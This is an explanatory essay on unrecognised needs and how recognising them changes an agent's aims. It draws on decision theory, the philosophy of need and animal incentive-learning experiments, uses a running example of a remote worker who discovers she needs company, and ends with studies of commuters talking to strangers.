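# Unrecognised Needs and How Recognising Them Changes an Agent's Aims

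## Needs, wants and preferences, and the model that takes preferences as given

An unrecognised need is something an agent must have to avoid harm or to reach a goal it already holds, but does not believe it must have. An agent is anything that can choose between courses of action, usually a person but sometimes an animal or an organisation. The idea is relevant to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and values, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both normally assume that the agent already has preferences and that these do not change. This makes it hard to describe, in either theory, someone who discovers a need and then begins to live differently, because it is not obvious which part of the description should change.

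Suppose a woman called Mara accepts a job she can do from home, for the pay and the quiet. Some months later she is sleeping badly and inventing errands, such as walking to the post office for stamps she will not use. She meets her colleagues in person once a week, and eventually notices that she comes home from these meetings cheerful and sleeps well that night. She concludes that she needs company. Before long she wants a different working life and is looking at office jobs she would have turned down a year earlier.

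### Needs and wants

If going without company harms Mara, she needs it, and she needed it even during the months when she had not thought of it. This is an absolute need, which is a need for something an agent must have to avoid harm. A relative need is for something an agent must have to reach a goal it already has. Mara has a relative need for a fast internet connection because she would no longer need it if she gave up the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Wiggins draws much the same distinction between "categorical" and "instrumental" needs.

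Brian Barry denied that absolute needs are a separate kind. He argued in 1965 that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that only the Y matters. If Mary needs a hat, it is sensible to ask what for, and the answer (to avoid sunburn) is informative. Wiggins replies that some claims of need have no Y to fill in. For example, people who know what a baby is don't ask why it needs a clean nappy. He thinks avoiding harm is part of what "need" means in such cases, not a further purpose. In Mara's case, Barry's view makes the interesting question whether she has, or ought to have, the end that company serves. On Wiggins's view, she can need company whatever her ends are, so a need she discovers may conflict with everything she is pursuing.

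Company is arguably an absolute need. David Braybrooke includes companionship among the needs people must meet to function as citizens, parents, householders and workers, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough include "significant primary relationships" in their list. But such lists are general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it. For example, one person may need music for recreation and another may need mountains. Knowing that Mara needs company therefore doesn't settle whether she should change jobs or join a choir. The difference between a standing need and an unmet one helps to explain how she overlooked hers. Everybody has a standing need for sleep, but it is unmet only in people who are tired. In an ordinary office, Mara's standing need for company would have continued to be met without any effort on her part.

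A want is a state of mind directed at something, and it depends on how the agent sees that thing. Mara did not want to go to the weekly meeting while she thought of it as an interruption, even though it supplied what she needed. Small children who refuse vegetables are in a similar position. People also want plenty of things they don't need. An agent can also have a need without feeling it as one, and animal experiments suggest that even a hungry animal has to learn by experience what a food is worth to it.

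### Preferences, utilities and aims

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that psychologists distinguish a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which ranks one thing against another. Mara can want both quiet and company, and her preference shows when she has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Theorists disagree about what a preference is. Most philosophers treat it as a judgment in the agent's mind that helps to explain her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining it by the choices themselves, an approach now called revealed preference. His definition suits theorists who want one theory to cover people, bees and firms. But it leaves little room for Mara's story, because if her preference for working at home is simply her choosing to work at home, she cannot have been wrong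 about it.

An aim, or end, is what an agent acts to bring about. It is final if the agent pursues it for its own sake and instrumental if for the sake of something else. Decision theory includes a version of this distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, agents value outcomes for their own sake and acts for the outcomes they may lead to. So a description of Mara could include company either as part of an outcome she cares about or as a means to one.

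### The standard model

The model begins with an agent's ranking of options, which it assumes is complete and transitive. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent whose preferences aren't transitive can lose money for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, trades it for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up thirty cents poorer with the stamp she started with. Critics answer that the argument works only if a suitable price for each swap always exists.

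Completeness is harder to defend, and it is the hardest condition to meet when an agent has an unrecognised need. It requires Mara to rank a quiet week alone against a noisy week in company before she has lived through either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that the agent could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules.

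If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it by giving more preferred options higher numbers. For choices under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers also matter. One way to measure them is with lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

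The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs that act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. Suppose Mara thinks about pay, noise and whether she will be rested when she is deciding. She gives the home job a utility of 10 if she is rested and 2 if she is worn out. The office job pays less and is noisier, so she gives it 7 and 1. She puts the chance of being rested at 0.9 in either job.

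EU(home) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

EU(office) = 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

She takes the home job, and by the model's lights she is right to.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what an agent's preferences must be like for this formula to represent them. Besides completeness and transitivity, their theorem uses two conditions on lotteries. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. An agent who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. But the theorem takes her ranking as given, and does not explain where it came from or show whether she knows what is good for her.

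Game theory uses the same utility numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a player's payoff as the number her utility function assigns to an outcome. In simple games where players move in turn and see every move, they can reason backwards from the final outcomes, working out what the last player would choose, then the player before that, and so on to the opening move. This works only if every outcome has its payoffs assigned before anyone moves. For example, Mara's employer might offer her either a home contract or an office one, using her payoffs to predict whether she will accept or walk away. If those payoffs change six months into the contract, the employer will have relied on payoffs she no longer has.

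In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) split the assumption that preferences are given into two parts. The first is that an agent never changes her fundamental preferences over fully described outcomes. The second is that these preferences come from outside the theory, which does not explain how she came to have them. Only her derived preferences over actions may change, when she learns more about where those actions lead. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, they object that this picture leaves out changes that come from experience and involve more than new information.

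### Why theorists hold preferences fixed

Economists hold tastes fixed largely so that they can make predictions. An economist who lets tastes shift whenever behaviour shifts can explain any behaviour afterwards but can't predict it. "Her tastes changed" would explain Mara's move to an office, but it would explain any other move equally well. If tastes are fixed, a change in behaviour has to come from something an observer can look for, such as a new price, a new option or new information. George Stigler and Gary Becker took this approach furthest, arguing in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as both stable and alike across people. Even someone who doubts that can see why holding tastes fixed is useful, since economists then have to look for what Mara might have learned.

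Fixed preferences also provide a standard for judging welfare. On one widely used view, people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. This standard gives a clear answer when a person has one set of preferences, but Mara's have changed. When she signed the contract, she ranked the home job as the better life, and she now ranks it as the worse one. The standard does not by itself determine which ranking should count.

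A common repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the preferences a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. This would probably favour the later Mara, who knows more about how solitude affects her. But there is no easy way to work out what anyone's idealised preferences would be. The repair also assumes that the two rankings differ only because of information, which is the point at issue.

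### Four things that could have happened to Mara

Mara may always have wanted to be rested and only now have learned that, for her, rest depends on company. Her new wish for company would then be instrumental, and the standard model can represent this by changing only a probability and leaving every utility as it was. If her chance of being rested at home falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the home job is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than the 6.4 she still assigns to the office. One way to test this account would be to offer her a harmless pill that restored her sleep. If she took it and stayed happily at home, the account would look right. If she slept soundly and still wanted colleagues around her, the account would be incomplete.

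Perhaps Mara learned about a taste she had all along. She believed that a quiet, rested life alone was worth 10 to her, but it was only ever worth 5. Correcting that number and keeping the probabilities the same lowers the home job's expected utility to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, so the office job again comes out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes something close to this when it notes that a person whose ranking seems incomplete may have a complete one, which they can discover by observation or introspection. To fit this idea into expected utility theory, a theorist has to add Mara's uncertainty about her own utility function to the calculation above, in which she knew her utilities.

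Both of these accounts assume that Mara considered the possibility of loneliness and misjudged it, but she may not have considered it at all. The outcomes in her calculation were described by pay, noise and rest, and didn't specify whether she would be lonely. If she had merely thought loneliness unlikely, it would still have been included, with a small weight. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory takes the full set of outcomes as given, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this sort of unawareness as a challenge to every existing normative theory of choice. Mara could have allowed for the gap, perhaps by asking for a trial period, only if she had suspected that there was something about working alone she hadn't considered.

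Finally, her final aims may have changed. When she took the job she did not care about company for its own sake, and now she does. The figure can fall from 10 to 5, just as it does with the hidden taste. But if the taste was there all along, 10 was a mistake when she signed the contract, whereas if her aims changed, 10 was correct then and 5 is correct now. We cannot tell which happened by watching her choose a job. A trial month at home before she signed might have revealed a hidden dislike of solitude, but it might also have changed her aims.

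An example from Dietrich and List raises the same difficulty. After suffering from gallstones, a man starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich. They describe this as a change in which properties of food motivate him. A defender of fixed preferences could reply that the man always preferred to avoid that sort of pain and has now learned which meals cause it.

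The four accounts can also combine. Mara might have first considered loneliness as an outcome because of the weekly meeting, and then learned over several weeks how much she minded it. The accounts differ in how they treat the need itself. An absolute need for company would have been there to recognise when she took the job, even if her final aims changed afterwards, whereas a need that depends on an aim she acquired later would not. Which account fits a case depends on how the need went unnoticed, what brought it to light and what the person did next, and the evidence on each comes from different fields.

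## How a need can exist without being recognised

Mara needed company for months without suspecting it. This is possible because what a person needs depends on her constitution and circumstances, not on how she thinks about the thing she needs. David Wiggins expresses this by saying that "need" is not an intentional verb. "Want", in its usual sense, is intentional, because whether a person wants something depends on how she sees it. A sailor with scurvy in 1700 needed ascorbic acid and might have wanted lemons, but it would be odd to say that he wanted ascorbic acid, since nobody had heard of it.

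In *Knowledge of Need* (2011), Stephen McLeod accepts Wiggins's argument and adds that trees have needs, although they have no mental lives. An unrecognised need is therefore different from a repressed wish. In 1959 Paul Taylor used the phrase "unconscious needs" for things like neurotic compulsions and anxieties, but McLeod does not count these as needs.

### What makes a claim of need true

Wiggins explains absolute need with the example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We can agree that the suit costs £200 and still deny that he needs the money, because he doesn't need the suit. As McLeod (2014) explains in *Absolute Biological Needs*, Wiggins thinks the man would have to show that he "cannot get on without" the suit, or that his life will be blighted if he doesn't have it. It wouldn't be enough to name some purpose the suit would serve.

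*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) describes how Wiggins uses the futures that could realistically follow from the present to state the link between need and harm precisely. On this account, Mara needs company if she comes to no harm in some of those futures and has company in every future where she comes to no harm.

Colton thinks this test is too strict. Suppose someone is stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. We would say that she needs a fire, needs warm clothes, and needs a vehicle to drive to safety. But she could survive without any one of these if she had another, so by Wiggins's test she needs only something that will keep her warm or get her out. Colton proposes instead that a person needs something if her life would go worse, in a particular way, without it than with it. He extends this to cover risk, since people need to keep away from a bomb that has a 70% chance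 of exploding, even though it might not explode.

The two tests differ on how specific a need Mara can discover. By Wiggins's test, she needs some form of company, but she doesn't need an office job if a choir would do. By Colton's, she may need the office job if she wouldn't join a choir. On both tests, the need is a fact about what would happen to her with and without company, and she can experience only one of those at a time. This helps explain Colton's remark that people have never thought of much of what they need.

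McLeod (2015) argues in *Two Philosophies of Needs* that it may always make sense to ask what someone needs a thing for, but the answer does not have to be a purpose. "Brown needs food in order to survive" can simply mean that Brown will die without food, whatever Brown is trying to do. McLeod is replying to Barry, who holds that every claim of need is short for "needs it in order to" do something. Barry's view might seem to make needs depend on the mind, because purposes do. Antony Flew, who takes Barry's side, ties a person's needs to what that person wants or would want. McLeod answers that oxygen is necessary for breathing whether or not someone wants to breathe.

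He then poses a dilemma about plants for Barry's side. If "purposes" means conscious aims, a plant can need water only because somebody wants it to live, which is hard to believe. If the word also covers natural functions and outcomes such as survival, Wiggins can agree that people always need things for some purpose without giving up absolute needs. Per-Erik Liss ties needs to goals and accepts the awkward consequence that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. It seems more natural to say that he needs food and has decided to go without.

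A person can have an unrecognised need even if Barry is right and Wiggins is wrong. Mara wanted to sleep well but did not know that this took company, so on Barry's view she could still have had a need she was unaware of. She could not, on his view, have had a need that served no one's ends.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the word "need" has more than one meaning. Wiggins thought it has a separate sense for absolute needs. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that it has one meaning and that context determines which standard the speaker has in mind. "Hillary needs water" is usually about what she must have to avoid harm, while "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates" is about what she must have to win a nomination under the election rules. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, agrees that the word has one meaning but thinks Wiggins was partly right, because sentences with a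 certain grammatical form typically concern the welfare of the person who has the need.

This affects what counts as evidence that someone has overlooked a need. If Mara said in her first month at home that she didn't need people around her, she may have meant that she could do her work without them, and she may have been right. In that case, she was not denying that she needed company to stay well.

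### Whether people can feel their needs

According to McLeod's 2011 article, most philosophers who discuss how people know their own needs think that people feel them. Alan White wrote that one can feel a need for food, warmth or love just as one can feel a desire, though he allowed that one can feel a need one doesn't have. Dennis Stampe held that a person who grows faint because she needs oxygen feels that need. Agnes Heller went further and argued that we must treat as real every need that people feel to be real.

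McLeod could find no arguments in the literature for the view that people can feel all their needs, so he constructed three himself. The first is that needs are mental states, like desires, and people can feel all their mental states. He replies that trees would then have no needs. The second is that people ordinarily talk about feeling a need. He thinks such talk is too loose to be decisive, since a man who says he feels in need of a drink may mean only that he is thirsty. The third is that if people feel their own needs, they are the best judges of them, which helps to answer the charge that a politics of need is paternalistic. McLeod says this gives us a motive for wanting the view to be true, but no reason to think it is.

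McLeod's own case against the view relies on thirst. Al is on a long country walk, sees a pub and says that he needs a drink. McLeod distinguishes Al's need from his feeling of thirst, his urge to drink and his belief that he needs a drink. If Al knows he is taking a medicine that causes thirst, he may feel thirsty without believing that he needs to drink. Someone with a stomach injury may need to avoid drinking, despite being short of water and having a strong urge to drink. If Al feels pain, he must be in pain, but he can feel thirsty without needing a drink.

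These examples show that a person can feel a need without having it. They don't show that people never feel the needs they have, just as optical illusions don't show that people never see anything. McLeod's case doesn't depend on feelings being misleading, because he also argues that a need is a fact about what an organism cannot do without, rather than an experience.

Stampe could reply that we can perceive a thing without knowing what it is, as when someone sees a bird and takes it for a leaf. But even if Mara had been feeling her need for company all along, she would still have had to find out what the feeling was. McLeod points out that his account of how people come to know their needs requires only this.

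### Signs, symptoms and inference

On that account, needs are like medical conditions. Doctors distinguish signs, which they observe, from symptoms, which patients report. McLeod adds that a feeling can be a sign to the person who has it and becomes a symptom when she tells someone else. Hunger and thirst are evidence of needs, just as a headache is evidence of an illness.

A person has to infer a need from evidence. Someone who feels thirsty can reasonably conclude that she needs a drink unless she has a defeater, which is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't hold in this case. Al's knowledge of his medicine is a defeater. The inference also relies on a generalisation about what thirst usually indicates, and people learn such generalisations from experience. For example, gardeners see that roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that roses cannot flourish without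 it.

The inference becomes a habit with familiar needs. McLeod describes a woman called Bea who knows, as soon as she is short of breath, that she needs oxygen. She doesn't have to reason about it, but she or somebody else once had to work out the connection.

Thirst suggests a need for drink, but a person with recurrent knee pain may know only that something is wrong. She can't tell from the pain whether she needs painkillers, surgery or exercises. She often has to rely on testimony, such as a doctor's, and an expert may find a need that she would never have found alone. McLeod accepts that people normally know their everyday needs better than others do, but he thinks that Bob can know that Al needs something even when Al believes he needs not to have it.

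McLeod also distinguishes dispositional needs, which are standing needs like the need for sleep, from occurrent needs, which a person must satisfy now to avoid suffering. An occurrent need can already be met, as the need for oxygen is in anyone who is breathing normally. Mara could therefore have known, as most people do, that she needed company without realising that she was no longer getting enough. She may also need more of it than others. McLeod calls needs that vary from person to person "particular", and they are harder to discover because knowing what people in general need isn't enough.

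### The authority of felt needs

The worry about paternalism remains even if McLeod is right about knowledge. If other people can discover what Mara needs, they may feel entitled to arrange her life accordingly. Lawrence Hamilton appeals to felt needs partly to avoid this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with James Griffin's example of scholars who could have either a library extension or exercise equipment. The equipment is plausibly a need because it would serve their health, while the extension would serve aims peculiar to scholars. But the scholars value the extension more, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment instead.

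Griffin's example is persuasive, but it is about how much a need should count against other things. The scholars can be entitled to decide that even if they can be wrong about what their health requires. So we can consistently hold that a doctor might know better than Mara what she needs and that only Mara has the right to decide what to do about it. Heller's principle is much harder to defend, because we would have to treat a thirst caused by medicine as a real need for water. It also doesn't help people whose needs produce no feeling.

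### Wanting as lacking what one needs

In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, David Hunter proposes that wanting something is lacking something one needs. He rejects the contrast between needs and wants that Wiggins relies on. What a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. Knives need to be sharp and geraniums need water, but no pebble is a better pebble than another, so a pebble has no needs as a pebble. A dry geranium wants water in the old sense in which a neglected house wants repair. For Hunter this is the only sense that matters, though people, unlike geraniums, can know what they want and act on it.

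People can therefore be wrong about their wants. In Hunter's examples, Sarah is short of protein and so wants it, although she is unaware of this and has no inclination to get any. Naveen thinks she wants vitamin D, but she already has enough.

The obvious objection is that people often want things they don't need, such as ice cream, and don't always want what they do need, such as exercise. Hunter answers that everybody needs a little joy at times, and that someone who says she doesn't want to exercise may mean only that she wishes she didn't need to. His answer about ice cream stretches the idea of need very far, since almost anything people enjoy could count as meeting a need for joy. He is somewhat attracted to the idea that "want" has several senses and that he is describing only one. That seems the better conclusion, because we still need a word for Mara's state of mind when she looked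 forward to working at home.

Hunter's proposal is more convincing as an account of what changes when someone recognises a need. If Sarah learns that she is short of protein and buys a steak, her body's need has not changed since the day before, but her belief about it has. Hunter thinks that such beliefs, together with beliefs about how to get things, explain what people do. He also distinguishes wanting from preferring. Sarah can want protein without knowing it, and so without having any preferences about it. In his terms, Mara wanted company from the start, but her preferences did not yet reflect this.

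Recognising a need doesn't settle what a person will do about it. Hunter describes a football coach who realises that she needs more training. The courses would fill her weekends, so she gives up coaching instead and no longer needs the training. If Mara's need for company is absolute, she can ignore it, but she can't get rid of it by giving up a goal as the coach did.

### Three ways to miss a need

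McLeod's account of the inference suggests three ways people overlook their needs, though he doesn't list them. Without help, a person will miss a need if they notice no symptom, don't connect the symptom with the right need, or are misled into explaining it by something else.

Sometimes there is no symptom to notice. Hunter points out that no characteristic feeling accompanies a lack of protein, and that even thirst apparently fades after a while in someone who still needs water. Behaviour can also fail to reveal a need, since a dehydrated rat may not look for water. Sarah could examine her feelings carefully and still not discover what she lacks. To find out, she would need a blood test or someone who knew what to look for.

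In other cases the person notices a symptom but misjudges what they need. The man with the stomach injury does this if he takes his thirst as a sign that he should drink, when he needs to get water some other way. Mara did it when she felt restless and concluded that she needed stamps. Mistakes like hers can be hard to correct, because acting on them may help a little. If she chatted with the clerk at the post office, she would have come home feeling better and might have thought the walk was the reason.

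A person can also trace a symptom to the wrong cause. Suppose Al is still taking the medicine that makes him thirsty, and he goes for a long walk on a hot day. This time he really is dehydrated, but he blames the pills and walks past the pub. He has a defeater, as before, but now it misleads him. Mara might similarly have blamed her bad nights on her mattress, though she could at least have tested that idea by buying a new one. If she had still slept badly, she would have had reason to look for another cause, but not yet to think it was loneliness.

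## How experience turns a need into a goal in animals and people

### Acquired thirst

Young rats have to learn to look for water when they are short of it. Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000), in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, found that rats of weaning age do not seek water when they are dehydrated, although their bodies react to dehydration from very soon after birth. When the researchers kept young rats from becoming dehydrated, the rats took longer to develop this response, but a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish it.

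Only part of drinking has to be learned in this way. Myers and Hall (2001) report in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course of drinking in weanling rats* that a dehydrated rat only two days old will lick and swallow more when someone puts water in its mouth. Rats start walking up to water and drinking it much later, normally after they have been weaned and have eaten dry food. Myers and Hall found that rats that had already started drinking while dehydrated drank a larger share of their water early in a later test, though they did not drink more in total. Earlier dehydration by itself made no difference, and neither did earlier contact with water.

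Food seems to work similarly. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe young rats that ate much less than they needed after first going without food, but quickly learned to eat more. In another experiment, rat pups looked for food when hungry only if they had eaten while hungry before.

These rats need water to survive, and after the experience they pursue it, which they did not do before. It is less clear that they come to believe anything. A learned link between dehydration and approaching water would produce the same behaviour, and Myers and Hall favour an explanation of that kind. So the experiments show how a need can begin to guide what an animal does, which is only part of what happens when a person recognises a need.

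### Incentive learning

Adult rats know how to find water, but they can be slow to see that a particular drink would relieve their thirst. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned a sugar solution and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them the lever and chain again. The action that had earned the sugar solution was now the better choice, but *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that the rats favoured it only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty.

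During the test, neither action produced a reward, which psychologists call testing in extinction. The rat had to rely on what it already knew, because it couldn't taste the sugar solution and find out how good it was.

In 1992 Bernard Balleine did much the same with different levels of hunger. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat as much as they liked before the test. Half the rats had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before training began, and those rats pressed less when they were full. The others pressed as often as hungry rats did, even though they no longer needed the food. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while full pressed more when they became hungry only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, notes that full rats stop pressing after a few trials when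 the lever does deliver food.

In incentive learning, an animal learns from direct experience how much an outcome is worth in a given bodily state. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed a similar idea in 1949, arguing against the view that a stronger drive simply makes an animal do more of whatever it has learned to do.

Lopez and colleagues tested the idea with thirst, using 32 rats in four groups. For six days the rats alternated between going 22.5 hours without water and having as much as they wanted. Half tried a flavoured sugar or starch solution on their thirsty days, and half tried it on the other days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half the rats from each of these conditions had free access to water. The table gives lever presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

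| When the rats had tried the solution before training | Tested while thirsty | Tested after free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

The rats in the bottom right-hand cell pressed reliably less than the other three groups. They were the only rats that were no longer thirsty and had also learned how much they valued the solution when not thirsty. The differences among the other three groups, including the one at 107%, were not statistically reliable.

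The opposite change, where an animal's need increases, is more relevant to unrecognised needs. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained four groups of seven rats to press a lever for a solution while they had plenty of water, then made some of the rats thirsty. Thirsty rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more than the other groups. Thirsty rats that had drunk it only when they had plenty of water pressed no more than rats that weren't thirsty.

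The groups were small, and the rats that pressed most in the test had also pressed somewhat faster at the end of training, though a statistical adjustment suggested this did not explain the result. In a reassuring second part of the experiment, the lever delivered the solution again, and both thirsty groups pressed for it at about the same rate. Thirst had made the drink more rewarding for all of them, but some had to taste it before their behaviour reflected this.

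Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested whether drinking while thirsty had merely made the rats more excitable in the experimental box. They gave each rat one solution while it was thirsty and a different one while it was not, then trained it to press a separate lever for each. When the rats were thirsty, they favoured the lever for the solution they had previously drunk while thirsty. General excitement could not explain this preference, because a rat was in the same box and just as thirsty whichever lever it pressed.

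The rats had learned which lever produced the drink, but not what the drink was worth to them in their new state, so they were wrong about its utility rather than the probability of getting it. Some theorists model such cases as an agent learning its own tastes.

Mara may have been in a similar position, because most of her experience of company would have come from ordinary offices, where she had plenty of it. If people resemble the rats in this respect, she would have learned little from that experience about how much she would value company after a week alone. The weekly meeting was her first chance to learn this.

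### Enjoying something and learning from it

Work on mice suggests that an animal can enjoy something more in a new state without learning to seek it. Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, trained mice to press one lever for access to a second, which delivered sugar solution. During training, the mice had gone only two hours without food. The researchers then took food away from 11 of the mice for 16 hours and kept five on the two-hour schedule. Over an hour, each mouse received about 30 servings of the solution without having to press a lever. The hungrier mice licked more. In a five-minute test the next day, with no solution available, they pressed the first lever more than they had in training, and the other mice did not.

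The direct comparison between the two groups was only borderline significant, but a follow-up experiment supported the result. All the mice in it became hungrier, and the researchers varied whether the mice tasted the solution again and whether they returned to the box. Tasting the solution outside the box made the mice press more, but spending time in the box without the solution did not.

Baltz and colleagues then reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while the mice were tasting the solution in their new state. Hungrier mice still found it more palatable, judging by how they licked, but they did not carry the new value over to the later test. Switching off cells in the region only while the mice were drinking had a similar effect.

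Experiencing the value of something and storing that value for later decisions therefore seem to depend on partly different processes. People might also experience a value without storing it, for ordinary reasons other than brain damage. Mara, for example, could have come home cheerful from several meetings before that affected her plans for the following week.

Researchers have found incentive learning with many other rewards. Burton and Balleine list warmth, sex, the effects of drugs, and foods that have made an animal ill. A study of *motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeated Balleine's result with hungry rats and found that the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received. One reason may be habits, which Burton and Balleine describe as responses that particular surroundings trigger after long practice, without the animal considering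 the value of the outcome. An animal acting from habit might press the lever even when it knows the food is no longer worth having.

### The salt exception

Rats that are short of salt do not need to taste it in that state before they want it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a small metal lever sliding out of the wall meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the taste and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that caused severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, with no salt water, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found that saltiness disgusting.

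The rats may have been reacting to a signal rather than choosing an action to get salt. If so, the experiment differs considerably from those in which rats pressed a lever to earn a drink. But an older experiment did use lever pressing. Spector (2015), in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes how Krieckhaus and Wolf trained six groups of thirsty rats in 1968 to press a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions, three of which contained sodium. The researchers then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. Rats that had once earned sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others. Further groups tested without a sodium deficiency showed no such increase.

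A defender of incentive learning could still reply that the box itself might have excited some of the rats in the 1968 experiment. Burton and Balleine note that signals and surroundings associated with salt can prompt a salt-deficient animal to act, and each rat had earned only one kind of drink, so some rats would have associated the box with sodium. A better test would give each rat two levers, only one of which had ever produced sodium. Lopez and Paredes-Olay used two levers for this reason.

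Whichever explanation is right, an animal can sometimes pursue what satisfies a need without having satisfied that need before. Sodium is essential and nothing can replace it, so animals clearly benefit from being born with a way of responding to its absence. Spector reports that salt-deficient rats offered a sodium solution for the first time lick it vigorously within seconds, well before it could have done them any good. They may have tasted some salt in their ordinary food, but it had never relieved a deficiency.

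Even so, rats in the 1968 experiment that had never earned sodium from the lever did not press it much when they became deficient. Their bodies may have prepared them to want sodium, but they had to learn where to get it.

### How close the reward is

Hunger and thirst can also change how hard an animal works for a reward without the animal tasting it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, discuss results by Robert Rescorla that seemed to contradict incentive learning. Rescorla made rats ill once after they had consumed a particular reward, and they then worked less for it without having tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that in their own earlier experiments, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's equipment had no panel, so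 fewer steps separated pressing the lever from eating.

In one experiment, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Straight after drinking it, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received the injection six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the rats injected straight after drinking did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, some rats tasted the solution again after the illness and then did less of the first action too.

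Dickinson's own experience followed the same pattern. According to the essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, he ate watermelon one afternoon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

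The essay suggests that bodily reactions of this kind respond to what is about to happen and fade quickly when an outcome is several steps away. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared only eight seconds before the salt water, and the rat didn't have to do anything to get the water. A rat working for sugar solution has to press, walk over and drink. Those extra steps might explain much of the difference between the experiments, though an inborn response to salt could also matter.

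If people are similar, they will be worst at recognising a need when they are planning well ahead. Mara chose her job months before she would be lonely in it. She might have reacted differently to the same choice on a Friday evening after four days alone.

### Talking to strangers

Researchers cannot easily deprive people of company for long enough to repeat these experiments, but they can ask people how they expect to feel in company and compare the answers with how they actually feel. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder did this in 2014 with commuters around Chicago. In a summary that shares their paper's title, *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Rowcliffe counts nine experiments with over 800 commuters.

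On trains and buses, researchers randomly assigned commuters to talk to a stranger, sit alone with their thoughts or do whatever they normally did. Other commuters only predicted how each kind of journey would feel, and they expected talking to a stranger to be the least pleasant. The commuters who did talk to a stranger reported the most pleasant journeys. The British Psychological Society notes that this was true of both introverts and extraverts. It adds that a single chat is different from a daily commute, when a person might worry about getting stuck with the same talkative passenger every morning.

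The commuters also expected only about 40% of strangers to be willing to talk, but everyone they approached talked to them, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*.

The later experiment in London complicates this picture. Schroeder, Lyons and Epley (2021), in *Hello, stranger?*, recruited 466 commuters at four stations in and around London, of whom 383 completed the study. The three instructions were similar, but this time each person predicted how the journey would go and then reported how it had gone. Again, the commuters asked to talk had a better journey, and they also learned more. But the Londoners had, on average, predicted that a journey with conversation would be more pleasant than one without.

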